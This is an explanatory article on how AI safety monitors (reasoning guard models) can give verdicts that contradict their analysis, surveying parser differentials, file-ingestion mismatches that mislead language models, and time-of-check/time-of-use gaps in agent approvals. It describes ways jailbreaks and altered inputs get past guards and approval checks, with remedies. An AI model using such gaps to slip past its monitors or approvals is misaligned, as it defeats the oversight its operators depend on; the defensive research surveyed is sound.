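# Attacks that exploit inconsistency between an AI monitor's analysis and its verdict

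## Monitors that reason before they decide

An AI monitor is a model or program that inspects the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and decides whether to allow them. Companies that run chatbots, or agents that use software tools, add monitors because training alone does not make the main model refuse everything it should. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely and adds separate layers that detect unsafe inputs and outputs, an approach that its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls "defense in depth". *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists monitoring as one form of oversight, alongside audits before deployment and investigations after an incident.

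Many monitors are language models. A guard model is one that developers have trained to classify prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer has prompted to grade or classify text. Either can give its verdict straight away, as a label or a score. Several guards released since 2025 first write an analysis of the case (also called a rationale, a critique or a chain of thought in papers) and then state the verdict. The verdict of such a guard can contradict its analysis, and an attacker might try to cause this.

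### One question on its way through

NVIDIA's developer guide *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* gives a complete example in which a user asks, "What are the benefits of regular exercise?" The guard is a small language model with four billion parameters that runs alongside the larger main model, which answers the user. Before the main model receives the question, NVIDIA's connecting software copies it into a fixed prompt for the guard. The prompt lists 22 categories of harm, including violence, malware and unauthorized advice, and specifies the format of the guard's answer.

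The guard then generates text. If the developer has switched reasoning on, the text opens with an analysis set off by a pair of markers. For the exercise question, the analysis might be a single sentence saying that the user wants general health information and no category applies. The verdict follows on a line that labels the prompt "unharmful". In the next step, label extraction, a short ordinary program called the parser searches the guard's text for that line and converts the label into a yes or a no. If the result is yes, the question goes to the main model, which replies with a few lines about cardiovascular health and stronger muscles, and the guard then checks the reply. In the guide's other example, a question about shoplifting, the label is "harmful" and the user gets a one-line refusal.

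The analysis can influence which label the guard produces. A language model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so the analysis is already in the guard's context when it writes the word "unharmful". The analysis plays no direct part in extracting the label or in the action that follows, and a sample parser in NVIDIA's guide deletes it before searching for the label.

### Guards with and without an analysis

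Older guards give a verdict without first writing an analysis. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) place Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the research model WildGuard in this group. They say these guards are efficient and perform well on many benchmarks, but that the output gives little evidence of how the guards reached a decision.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to supply that evidence in *GuardReasoner*. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples from existing safety datasets, along with the correct labels, and had it write the reasoning that leads to those labels, about 460,000 steps in all. They then trained Llama models of three sizes, from one to eight billion parameters, on this material to produce reasoning and labels together. In a second stage, they sampled several outputs for each example and, where the model was sometimes right and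 sometimes wrong, trained it to prefer the right outputs. The finished guard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. The developer supplies a written policy along with the content, and the model returns a conclusion and its reasoning. A conventional classifier is trained without the policy text, on thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, and has to learn the rule from them. Changing the rule therefore means training the classifier again, whereas a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the written policy instead. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies of this kind, for instance in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

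NVIDIA's guard from the exercise example, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, appeared in November 2025. It also accepts a custom policy, and with reasoning switched off, it prints only the label lines. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, the page for the hosted version, now marks that version as deprecated. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), a guard for text and images released in June, also supports both reasoning and custom policies.

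The developers used different methods to train these guards. For GuardReasoner, they started with the label and had GPT-4o write an explanation to fit it. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) did the same with DeepSeek-R1 in *Safety Through Reasoning*, the NVIDIA study behind the Nemotron guard. Some of the explanations mentioned the label they were supposed to arrive at, so the team filtered and regenerated them. OpenAI began by rewarding Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard reproduces in open form, when its judgement matched that of human experts. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company put no direct training pressure on the released models' reasoning, which can therefore contain made-up content and language that does not reflect the policy in force. Neither training a guard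 to imitate explanations of known answers nor rewarding it for correct answers guarantees that its analysis and verdict will agree.

### Who reads the analysis

Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California, San Diego, shows a typical way of separating the verdict from the reasoning. In its sample program, gpt-oss-safeguard returns a record with a field called "violation", which holds 0 or 1. The program blocks the request if the value is 1 and otherwise allows it. The reasoning can arrive in a separate field, which the program does not use and which the guide tells developers not to show to users. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the documentation for a software library that wraps the model, describes much the same arrangement. The final word, VIOLATION or SAFE, sets the result, and the full text goes into a field named "explanation". The library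 handles NVIDIA's guard in the same way.

These programs act on the label alone when they pass or reject a request. If anyone reads the analysis, it is a person, usually later. OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* reserves the raw reasoning for developers and safety practitioners, who can use it to debug a policy or judge whether to trust a decision. The programs' reliance on the label is a reason to have other safeguards besides the guard, and NVIDIA advises developers to use its model as part of a broader moderation system, not as the sole decision-maker.

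### What the analysis is for, and what it costs

Developers most often give custom policies as the reason for building these monitors. OpenAI's example is a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which general safety classifiers have no rule against. NVIDIA's guide describes a shop assistant that should discuss only the shop's electronics. OpenAI also recommends these monitors when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when a developer has too few examples to train one. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu and colleagues likewise argue that a guard tied to a fixed list of categories struggles with new types of harm. Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy mostly on custom policies, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

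A monitor's explanation can also be useful in itself. Liu and colleagues took cases where GuardReasoner contradicted the dataset's label and asked three people to relabel them after showing them the guard's prediction and explanation. The agreement rate was 93.8%, and the guard scored higher on the corrected labels. Because the annotators saw the explanations while deciding, these results reflect how persuasive the explanations were as well as how sound they were.

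Guards that reason are slower because they generate far more text. Liu and colleagues found that the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner took 35.77 milliseconds and 260 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) per query, compared with 13.87 milliseconds and 17 tokens for a comparable guard without reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues measured a similar slowdown on their own models, where full-length reasoning added 170.7% to a baseline of 0.019 seconds. When they trained the guard to reason in a single sentence, the overhead fell to 34.9%. The Nemotron guard's training data uses such one-sentence analyses.

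Even milliseconds add up at the scale of a large service. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review. It also sometimes runs the reasoning in parallel with the conversation, so that the user does not have to wait but the system can still intervene.

### How researchers score a guard

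Researchers score guards by comparing their labels with labels that people have assigned, counting "harmful" as the positive class. Suppose that a guard receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless request (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. A guard can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so papers often report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful (80 of 125, or 64%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

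F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented guard's F1 is 0.71, but F1 depends on the mix of cases as well as on the guard. With the same recall and false-positive rate on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, it would be 0.86. False-positive rates also vary with the test material. Mozilla.ai measured 10% for gpt-oss-safeguard on XSTest and 44% on OR-Bench, both of which contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

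None of these measures takes the analysis into account. If a guard describes a harmful request correctly and then labels it harmless, it scores one false negative, exactly as if it had noticed nothing. Wang and colleagues object to this practice, and propose to judge a reasoning guard as a system that executes a policy. In their notation the guard receives a policy C and a text X, and produces an analysis R and a verdict Y:

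(R, Y) = f(C, X)

The analysis must then apply the policy correctly, and the verdict must follow from the analysis. A guard can fail the first requirement but meet the second, for example when its analysis misinterprets a request and its verdict follows from that misinterpretation.

### When the verdict contradicts the analysis

Wang and colleagues name the two ways a verdict can fail to follow from the analysis. In under-enforcement, the analysis finds a violation but the verdict is "safe", which may let harmful content through. An invented example is "The user wants a message that impersonates a bank in order to collect passwords. This is fraud. Prompt harm: unharmful." In over-enforcement, the analysis supports allowing the case but the verdict is "unsafe", which may block people who have done nothing wrong. An invented example is "The user asks how to kill a frozen program on a computer.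 No category applies. Prompt harm: harmful."

Both definitions describe how two pieces of text relate, without specifying which is right. If the analysis wrongly describes a harmless request as an attack, a verdict of "safe" contradicts the analysis but is correct, and the benchmark counts it as a success.

The attacks most often discussed in this field are jailbreaks, which OpenAI's evaluation report defines as adversarial prompts that purposely try to get around a model's refusals and obtain content it is not supposed to produce. If a guard protects the model, the prompt must get past the guard too. This can happen through an ordinary mistake, in which the guard misreads a disguised request, finds nothing wrong in its analysis, and labels the request harmless. Under-enforcement has the same practical result because the parser extracts the same word in both cases.

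If a monitor's verdict were easier to shift than its analysis, disagreement between the two would give an attacker an advantage that an ordinary mistake does not, because the attacker could leave the request undisguised and try to change only the label. But the disagreement could also help the defender. When a monitor writes "this is fraud" and then labels the request "unharmful", a person or a second program can find the contradiction. There is no such contradiction to find when the analysis is wrong too.

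## Parser differentials in conventional security

Security researchers have long studied attacks that exploit a disagreement between two components. In one family of these attacks, the components are parsers, programs that turn a string of bytes into a structure other software can act on. The code that extracts a yes or no from a guard's text is a very small parser. Databases, browsers and web servers contain much larger ones, and often two of them process the same input in turn.

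A parser differential is a case in which two programs interpret the same input differently. Let x be the input, A(x) the meaning that the first program derives from it, and B(x) the meaning that the second derives. A differential exists whenever

A(x) ≠ B(x)

Many differentials are harmless. One becomes a security flaw when a safety decision rests on A(x) but the effect comes from B(x):

check(A(x)) = allow, check(B(x)) = block, and the system acts on B(x)

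The check itself may be correct. It gives the right answer about A(x) and would have blocked B(x), but it never receives B(x). The input stays the same throughout, whereas in most check/use flaws something changes after the check. Testing either program alone may not reveal a problem, because each may treat x in a defensible way.

### A repeated key in CouchDB

JSON is a common text format in which a record is a list of names, called keys, each with a value. The record {"colour": "red", "colour": "blue"} contains the same key twice. The current JSON standard does not specify how a program should handle a repeated key (Go programming language team, 2025). One parser may keep "red", another may keep "blue", and a third may report an error.

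The database Apache CouchDB had two JSON parsers, one written in Erlang and the other in JavaScript. It stored user accounts as JSON records, with a "roles" key that listed the user's privileges. Users could not assign roles to themselves, and CouchDB checked each record against this rule before saving it. Apache CouchDB's official security advisory, *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), explains that if a record contained the key twice, the check used the second copy, but CouchDB later used the first to decide what the new user was allowed to do. An attacker could therefore create an administrator account by putting the administrator role in the first copy and leaving the second empty.

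The flaw affected every version of CouchDB. A second flaw let administrators run any command on the server, so ordinary users could combine the two flaws to do the same. The developers fixed the differential by changing the Erlang parser to keep the last copy, as the JavaScript parser already did. The standard allowed either behaviour, so the two parsers only had to match. Touzet (2017) reports in *Apache CouchDB CVE-2017-12635 and CVE-2017-12636* that the developers released the corrected versions a week before they published the details.

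### Monitors on a network

Two decades earlier, *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) described the same problem in network intrusion detection systems. These monitors copy the packets that cross a network and search them for signs of attack. They cannot observe what happens inside the destination computer, so they have to reassemble the message from its packets on the assumption that the destination will get the same result.

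Ptacek and Newsham named two ways to break this assumption. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the destination rejects. By mixing such packets into the traffic, the attacker breaks up the telltale string in the monitor's version of the message, while the destination receives the string intact. In evasion, the destination accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor's version is missing part of the attack. A stricter monitor is less open to insertion but more open to evasion. It is safe from both only if it treats every packet exactly as the destination does.

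Packets often do not contain enough information for a monitor to determine how the receiving machine will interpret them. For example, when fragments of a message overlapped, Windows NT always kept the data that had arrived first, while Linux sometimes replaced it with the newer data. To reconstruct the message correctly, a monitor needed information about which system the receiving machine ran. Ptacek and Newsham call a packet ambiguous if an important conclusion about it requires a second source of information.

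They tested four of the most popular products. All four detected a sample attack sent normally, but none detected it when the sender split the packets into fragments. SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four, correctly ignored the invalid packets in all three insertion tests, but it also ignored valid data in the packet that opens a connection, so it missed an attack placed there. RealSecure had one component that searched for attacks and another that replayed sessions for administrators, and the two reconstructed the same traffic differently.

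These monitors also fail open, so traffic continues to flow when the monitor gives no usable result. An attacker who could crash the monitor could then proceed unmonitored. A well-designed firewall, by contrast, fails closed, blocking all traffic if it stops working.

### Certificates and web requests

A browser uses a website's certificate to determine which cryptographic key belongs to the site's name. To get a certificate, the site's owner sends a request containing the name to a certificate authority, which checks that the applicant controls the name and then signs the certificate. If the authority and the browser extract different names from the same bytes, the authority vouches for one site and the browser trusts the certificate for another. Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) demonstrated such attacks in *PKI Layer Cake* and stressed how difficult it is to validate the names in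 certificate requests. Sassaman (2011), in *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, reported that the main companies affected had fixed most of the parsing flaws before the team presented them in public, but he was convinced that more such problems remained.

On the web, the two readers are often a gateway and the server behind it. The gateway filters requests and forwards the acceptable ones, sometimes sending many users' requests over a single connection. Both programs must work out where one request ends and the next begins. If they disagree, the server can find an extra request in bytes that the gateway treated as the contents of another. This is called HTTP request smuggling, after the protocol that browsers and web servers use. According to *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024), the gateway's access rules do not apply to the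 smuggled request, a cache may store the wrong page under an address, and a reply intended for one user may go to another.

### Why loosely specified formats breed these flaws

The certificate team found the flaws with a method that SemiAccurate (2009), a technology news site, called language-theoretic security. It treats an input format as a formal language, a set of valid strings defined by a grammar. A program should confirm that an input belongs to the language before acting on any part of it. Two programs cannot parse an input differently if they accept the same language and derive the same structure from each string.

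Few real formats meet this standard. HTTP/1.1 was still the most widely used version of the protocol when Kallus and colleagues wrote. It has a formal grammar, but only senders have to follow it. In nearly all cases, receivers may interpret a malformed message as they see fit. This reflects Jon Postel's robustness principle, which advises programs to be strict in what they send and lenient in what they accept. Leniency helps each program work with more of the others, but programs are lenient in different ways, and an attacker can send strings that they interpret differently.

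Programmers can also introduce differentials without noticing. HTTP message lengths are written in plain digits, but Kallus and colleagues found that the standard number-reading functions in C and Python also accept other characters, including signs and surrounding spaces. Python 3.6 began to accept underscores between digits as well, so a routine language update could give a web server a new differential with no change to its own code.

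It is also mathematically impossible to build a general tool that can check whether any two parsers agree. An algorithm can determine whether two regular grammars, the simplest class, describe the same language, but no algorithm can do this for every pair of context-free grammars, which can express nested structures such as brackets within brackets. Researchers can still search for inputs on which two parsers differ.

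### Differential testing

In differential testing, a program generates an input, gives the same bytes to every implementation under the same conditions, and compares how each one interpreted them. The researchers then discard the differences that do not matter, group the others by apparent cause, and study them by hand. Nobody has to know the correct interpretation in advance, so the method works even where no authoritative specification exists.

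The HTTP Garden applies this to more than 30 web servers and 19 gateways, caches and similar services. Each web server returns its own interpretation of a request, and each gateway passes the request to a simple program that returns whatever it received. Starting from a few sample requests, the tool makes random changes and keeps working on inputs that cause the servers to run new combinations of code. Kallus and colleagues added two filters to remove harmless differences. A discrepancy is "meaningful" if it remains after allowing for the choices that the standards leave open, and "durable" if at least one gateway forwards the request in a form on which the web servers still disagree. For each input that passes both filters, the tool fills in a matrix M, where

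M(i, j) = 1 if servers i and j disagree, and 0 otherwise

Inputs with identical matrices probably have the same cause, so the tool reports them together. The team found 122 distinct discrepancies and judged 39 of its bugs exploitable. Developers had patched 68 by the time of the paper.

*PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) tested pickle, a format with no official specification. Pickle is Python's own format for saving data, and many developers use it to share machine-learning models. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file, so a malicious file can run harmful code. Hugging Face, a site that hosts millions of models, therefore scans these files. The scanners rely on one Python module, pickletools, to read the instructions, while two other modules load the files.

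The tool, PickleFuzzer, generates a valid pickle program of up to 20 instructions by default and runs it through all three modules in identical environments. It then checks whether only some modules raised an error, and whether the two loading modules ended with different data in memory. In a week of testing, more than 42 million inputs triggered discrepancies, but only 13 discrepancies were distinct, and the tool found all of them within the first six minutes. A shorter run with larger inputs found one more.

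Four of the 14 discrepancies could let a malicious file past a scanner, because pickletools stopped with an error on a file that at least one loading module accepted. In Applegate and Kellas's example, the scanner displayed the error, but its summary listed no infected files. The scanner failed open, and anyone who read only the summary would have thought the file was safe. Python's developers have since fixed three of the four.

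An experienced code auditor spent about 60 hours examining the same modules without knowing the tool's results and also found 14 discrepancies, ten of which the tool had found. The tool was far faster, but it missed the other four, mostly because triggering them requires very large numbers or precise relations between sizes, which random generation rarely produces. A test that finds no further disagreement is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

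### What a person sees and what a model receives

The two interpreters need not both be ordinary programs. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, studied Office documents that a person views in Word, Excel or PowerPoint and then gives to an AI system. Usually, a program called an extractor takes text from the underlying file, and the language model receives only this text, not an image of the page. Li's main example is a budget whose total is stored as 1,000,000 in a cell formatted to show thousands. Excel displays $1,000, but most extractors pass on 1,000,000. The model may therefore base its answer on a different figure from the one a manager approved.

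Li first tested ten widely used extractors by placing unique marker strings in different parts of test files and looking for them in each extractor's output. In 31 kinds of location, at least one extractor's output differed from the normal view on screen. In 19 of these, an extractor passed on text that a person would not see, and in the other 12, an extractor dropped visible text. Six of seven spreadsheet extractors also gave the stored number instead of the displayed one, and four of five PowerPoint extractors put the text boxes of a test slide in the wrong order.

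In October 2026, he then built five kinds of misleading document and tried each ten times on eight products (four chat assistants and four coding agents). An attack counted as successful if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. None of the documents contained instructions to the model, so a filter for malicious instructions would have had nothing to detect.

| How the model's text differed from the screen | Trials in which the product was misled (of 80) |
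|---|---|
| A number appeared in its stored form | 70 |
| Hidden text appeared as ordinary content | 52 |
| A hidden fragment changed a visible word | 49 |
| Visible text, such as a footer, was missing | 46 |
| Text boxes appeared in another order | 40 |

The attacks succeeded in 257 of 400 trials, or 64%, and every product failed all ten trials of at least one kind of attack. The trials used a handful of documents that Li designed to mislead the products, so the 64% rate does not estimate how often ordinary files mislead them.

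In a second experiment, Li gave three current models only the extracted text and a neutral question about it. All three gave the false reading in every trial, but answered correctly every time when the text matched the screen. The models had therefore interpreted their input properly, and the error was in the extracted text. This also explains why Anthropic's chat assistant was misled in 80% of trials and its coding agent, Claude Code, in 24%, since the agent often unpacked the file and inspected its parts.

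Flagging the features that make the attacks possible would be impractical. In a sample of 2,229 real files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, which many extractors read although the slide show hides them. Among spreadsheets, 7% had a number format that materially changed a displayed value. Li's defence, Prism, instead reconstructs what a person would see. Its fast component applies the display rules in the Office file specification, which takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the specification does not determine the layout, a slower component renders the page with two separate programs, has a vision model transcribe both images, and compares the results.

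Prism restored the human view in all five scenarios. Its fast component also did so in 28 more test documents, where all 84 of the three models' answers were wrong without it and none were wrong with it. When Li used Prism only to check another extractor's output, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%). However, the slow component takes about 12 seconds, and nearly all presentations need it. The fast component also missed text too small for a person to see, and Li has not yet tested the slow one on such text.

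### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to use one parser's result for both the check and the action. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that the program that approves an AI agent's tool call can read it differently from the program that executes it. They recommend parsing the call once and passing on the result. A shared parser may still contain errors, but both components then make the same error, so the check at least applies to what takes effect.

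This is hard to arrange when different organisations write the two components, or when a single monitor watches many kinds of machine. The CouchDB developers only made two parsers agree on repeated keys, so the parsers may still disagree on other input. Someone must also decide which parser to change. Applegate and Kellas report that this was often unclear for pickle, because no specification defined the correct behaviour, and Python's maintainers declined some of the proposed changes. Where a standard exists, Kallus and colleagues hold all parties responsible for following it strictly, because a deviation that is harmless today can become exploitable when someone releases a new server.

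A second remedy is to convert the input to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing each meaning, before checking it. The system must then use only the converted version. HAProxy, a widely used gateway, partly adopted this remedy when it began removing leading zeros from message lengths. HAProxy already complied with the standard, but the change protected another company's server, which misread numbers with leading zeros.

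Partial conversion is less reliable. After Kallus and colleagues reported one smuggling attack, Google began to strip out the optional field involved, and Akamai began to reject requests with a particular character in part of it. Both measures missed a variant of the attack, which still worked. Even a complete converter can fail if the input has no single correct meaning. Li's example is a Word document containing the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating text box with the word "not". Different programs may put the box in different places, so Prism reports the ambiguity without choosing a reading.

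The remaining option is to reject ambiguous input. According to the *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, Go's old JSON package accepts repeated keys, whereas the new one returns an error. In the public discussion of the change, the Go contributor dsnet called repeated keys a security risk and cited the CouchDB flaw. Developers can switch the old behaviour back on to keep existing software working, but this restores the ambiguity in that software.

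The effect of rejection also depends on where the checker sits. A gateway that rejects a request keeps it from reaching the server. The evasion attacks of 1998 worked because a network monitor that inspects copies of packets cannot stop the originals, so a packet it rejects still reaches its destination.

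## Check/use flaws in conventional security

A check/use flaw occurs when a system uses something other than what it checked. Unlike a parser differential, it can occur even when all the programs interpret their input the same way. Usually the content has changed between the check and the use, or a name has come to refer to a different object. Security researchers call this common form a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gave an early analysis of it and traced the idea to operating-system studies from the 1970s.

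Let s_c be the state of the system at the check and s_u its state at the moment of use. The flaw matters when

check(s_c) = allow, check(s_u) = block, and the system acts on s_u

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw depends on timing, so the same test can pass many times and then fail. Preventing any changes between the check and the use would remove this flaw, but it would not fix a parser differential. CouchDB's two parsers interpreted the same input differently every time, however quickly one ran after the other.

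### A file name that comes to point elsewhere

On Unix, some programs run with full administrator privileges on behalf of an ordinary user. Suppose that such a program saves data to a file that the user names. The program could write to any file on the machine, so it should first confirm that the user has permission to write to this one. In Bishop and Dilger's main example, events run in this order:

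1. The program asks the operating system whether the user may write to the file called /tmp/X. The name refers to a harmless file, and the answer is yes.
2. The user deletes that file and makes the name /tmp/X refer to the system's password file.
3. The program opens /tmp/X and writes to the password file.

The operating system performed the first check correctly, then opened whichever file the name referred to by then. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw in the feature that logs a session to a file.

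Bishop and Dilger distinguish two conditions for an exploitable flaw. The programming condition is an interval between two operations, where the second relies on what the first established. The environmental condition is that an attacker can change the relevant facts during that interval. If /tmp/X were in a directory that only administrators could alter, the same code would be safe. Whether a program is vulnerable therefore depends on the machine that runs it as well as on its source code.

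They also compare path names with file descriptors. A path name is a route through the directories. The operating system follows that route again each time the name is used, so anyone who can alter a directory along it can make the name refer to a different file. A file descriptor is a number the program receives when it opens a file, and it keeps referring to that file whatever happens to the path name.

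To find such flaws, Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that searches source code for pairs of operations on the same path name. It reported 24 pairs in the mail program sendmail, and manual inspection confirmed that five were real flaws. One let users read other people's confidential files. Bishop and Dilger also proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has an exploitable flaw of this kind. In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu (2005) later listed 224 pairs of file operations that may allow the flaw and found new cases in common utilities, including the text editor vi.

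### Security monitors with the same flaw

Programs open files and connect to networks by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A system call wrapper is a monitor that intercepts these calls, inspects their arguments and decides whether the kernel may carry them out. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that an attacker could change some arguments after the wrapper had inspected them.

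The wrapper and the kernel share a single copy of simple arguments, such as a process number. Longer arguments, such as file names and network addresses, stay in the calling program's memory, and the call passes only their location. The wrapper copies a longer argument from that location to check it, and the kernel later makes its own copy to use. Between the two copies, another part of the calling program can replace the argument.

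Watson bypassed protections in all three wrapper systems he examined. One of them, GSWTK, came with 23 wrappers for Unix, and 16 had at least one check/use flaw. The safe ones included a wrapper that used only the number identifying the type of call, and another that relied on the kernel's own record of a process's privileges. Wrappers that only kept logs were also vulnerable, because they could record one command while the kernel ran another.

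The gap in GSWTK often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or roughly two to five microseconds on Watson's machine. In another system, it lasted over 430,000 cycles. Watson's attacks succeeded every time on all the systems, so the longer gap made the attack no easier in practice. His attacking program ran on the same computer as the monitor, could measure the timing, and could use a second processor to make the change while the first handled the call.

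Watson also examined several attempts to repair the wrappers. Making the arguments' memory read-only during a call disrupts legitimate programs that keep other data on the same memory page, and the system that tried this had other gaps in its protection. Copying arguments to a reserved area of the program's memory does not help if other threads can access that area. Checking again after the call may be too late, because the kernel may already have deleted a file or made a connection.

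### Agents that act on an old view

An AI agent takes a few seconds to choose an action after reading something, so the gap between check and use is far longer than in Watson's experiments. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study dedicated to the resulting flaws. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, adapts 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle banking, messages, travel and office work. It excludes tasks that are about prompt injection or need only one tool call. Lilienthal and Hong labelled 56 of the 66 tasks by hand as potentially vulnerable, because an earlier call reads something, such as a calendar, that a later call depends on staying unchanged.

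They tested three defences with agents based on GPT-4o:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Detecting risky pairs of tools from their descriptions | Caught 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those in the agent's own plans |
| Fusing two tool calls into one | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

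With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The labels mark places where a change could cause harm, so these figures do not measure how often attacks succeed.

The evidence was still thin in mid-2026. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on the subject. The second, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source browser agents on five real websites and on DynWeb, a benchmark of nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change.

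Seven of the agents failed when the layout changed, for example when an advertisement appeared over the button that the agent was about to click. These agents clicked at screen coordinates, which, like a path name, can come to refer to something else. The other three identified the button itself, so layout changes did not affect them. However, no agent coped when the reference stayed correct but the object changed, as when the price next to the button rose or a one-time password expired.

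### Approvals that no longer apply

Many agents ask a person or a monitor to approve an action before they carry it out. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published and fixed security advisories in which the approval did not cover what the agent's software then did. Thirteen concern OpenClaw and the rest concern Cursor and Claude Code, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

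| Approved | Executed | Did something change in between? |
|---|---|---|
| A command that runs a script | The same command, after someone rewrote the script | Yes |
| A queued action | The same action, after the operator tightened the policy | Yes |
| A command in one directory | The command in a different directory | No |
| A plugin at a fixed version | Another version with a matching name | No |

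Five advisories describe a change after the approval. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the software executed more than the approval covered. Vendors classified four of the five as TOCTOU flaws and none of the 12.

An approval can also become wrong without any attacker. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied automated controllers that need a guardrail's approval before each adjustment. They replayed recordings from five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher, and used a fixed rule to judge each action when it was approved and again eight simulation steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were correct at first were wrong by the second check.

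Four language models then acted as judges in the sensor network. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions that a judge approved were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures include approvals that were mistaken from the start, so they cannot measure how much of the problem was due to delay.

### Checking the object instead of its name

In the Unix case, the program can open the file first and then check the opened file through its descriptor, so changing the name no longer has any effect. The developers of sendmail fixed the flaw that exposed confidential files by switching to an operation that takes a descriptor.

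A file descriptor keeps the program on the same file, but anyone with write permission can still change the file's contents after the check, as the web page in DynWeb changed the price. The method also requires a stable reference, which an agent that sees only a screenshot does not have.

### Making the check and the use one step

An operation is atomic if nothing else can intervene partway through. Watson recommended moving security checks into the kernel, so that they run when the kernel is using an object and holds a lock that prevents changes to it. Linux, FreeBSD and Mac OS X had already adopted frameworks for this, though they differed in how fully they locked objects during a check.

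Databases offer a similar operation, the conditional write, which changes a record only if a stated condition still holds. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested it on 16 tasks that agents perform in computer infrastructure, such as restarting jobs and granting access. They made a second program change the data between the check and the write. Five of their 11 scripted conditions were harmful, and an agent with no check made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, or five in 11. An agent that checked first and wrote in a separate step had the same rate, so the separate check stopped none of the harmful cases under this worst-case timing.

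Conditional writes stopped all of them, but the choice of condition made a large difference to harmless work:

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|
| Nothing anywhere in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record's version number is the same | 80% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% |

A version number changes even when someone adds an irrelevant note to the record. Checking only the relevant facts avoids this, but can miss hazards that the developer's listed conditions don't cover. Zheng and colleagues added five such hazards, and all five got past the check.

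The version number must also come from a reliable source. In one variant, the language model reported which version it had read, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often reported the wrong number, which occasionally matched the new version. When the software kept its own record of what it had shown the model, there were no unsafe writes.

Atomicity requires one component to control both the condition and the effect. Jiang and colleagues point out that a browser has no operation that lets an outside agent check a page and click on it in one step. They suggest that browsers could briefly freeze part of a page or accept a click together with a condition. Lilienthal and Hong describe their fused tools as atomic, but another program could still make a change in the 0.07 seconds that remained between the two calls.

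The condition and the effect can also belong to separate services. If one service holds approvals and another holds customer records, the record service cannot lock the approval service. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues the permit, and the record service consumes it as it makes the change. The permit expires after a set time, but it remains valid until then even if someone withdraws the original approval. A short lifetime limits this risk, but slow requests may then fail.

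### Binding an approval to exactly what was approved

A digest is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different digest. A system can store the digest of whatever a person approved, compute it again before execution, and stop if the two differ. OpenClaw's developers fixed the rewritten-script flaw by making the software compare the script with a snapshot from the time of approval.

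The digest detects changes only in the data it covers. A digest of the command "run this script" stays the same when the script's contents change. Even a digest of the script doesn't cover the directory it runs in or the settings it inherits, and several of the 17 advisories concern such omissions. The program must also execute the same copy that it used for the digest, since the file could change before a second read.

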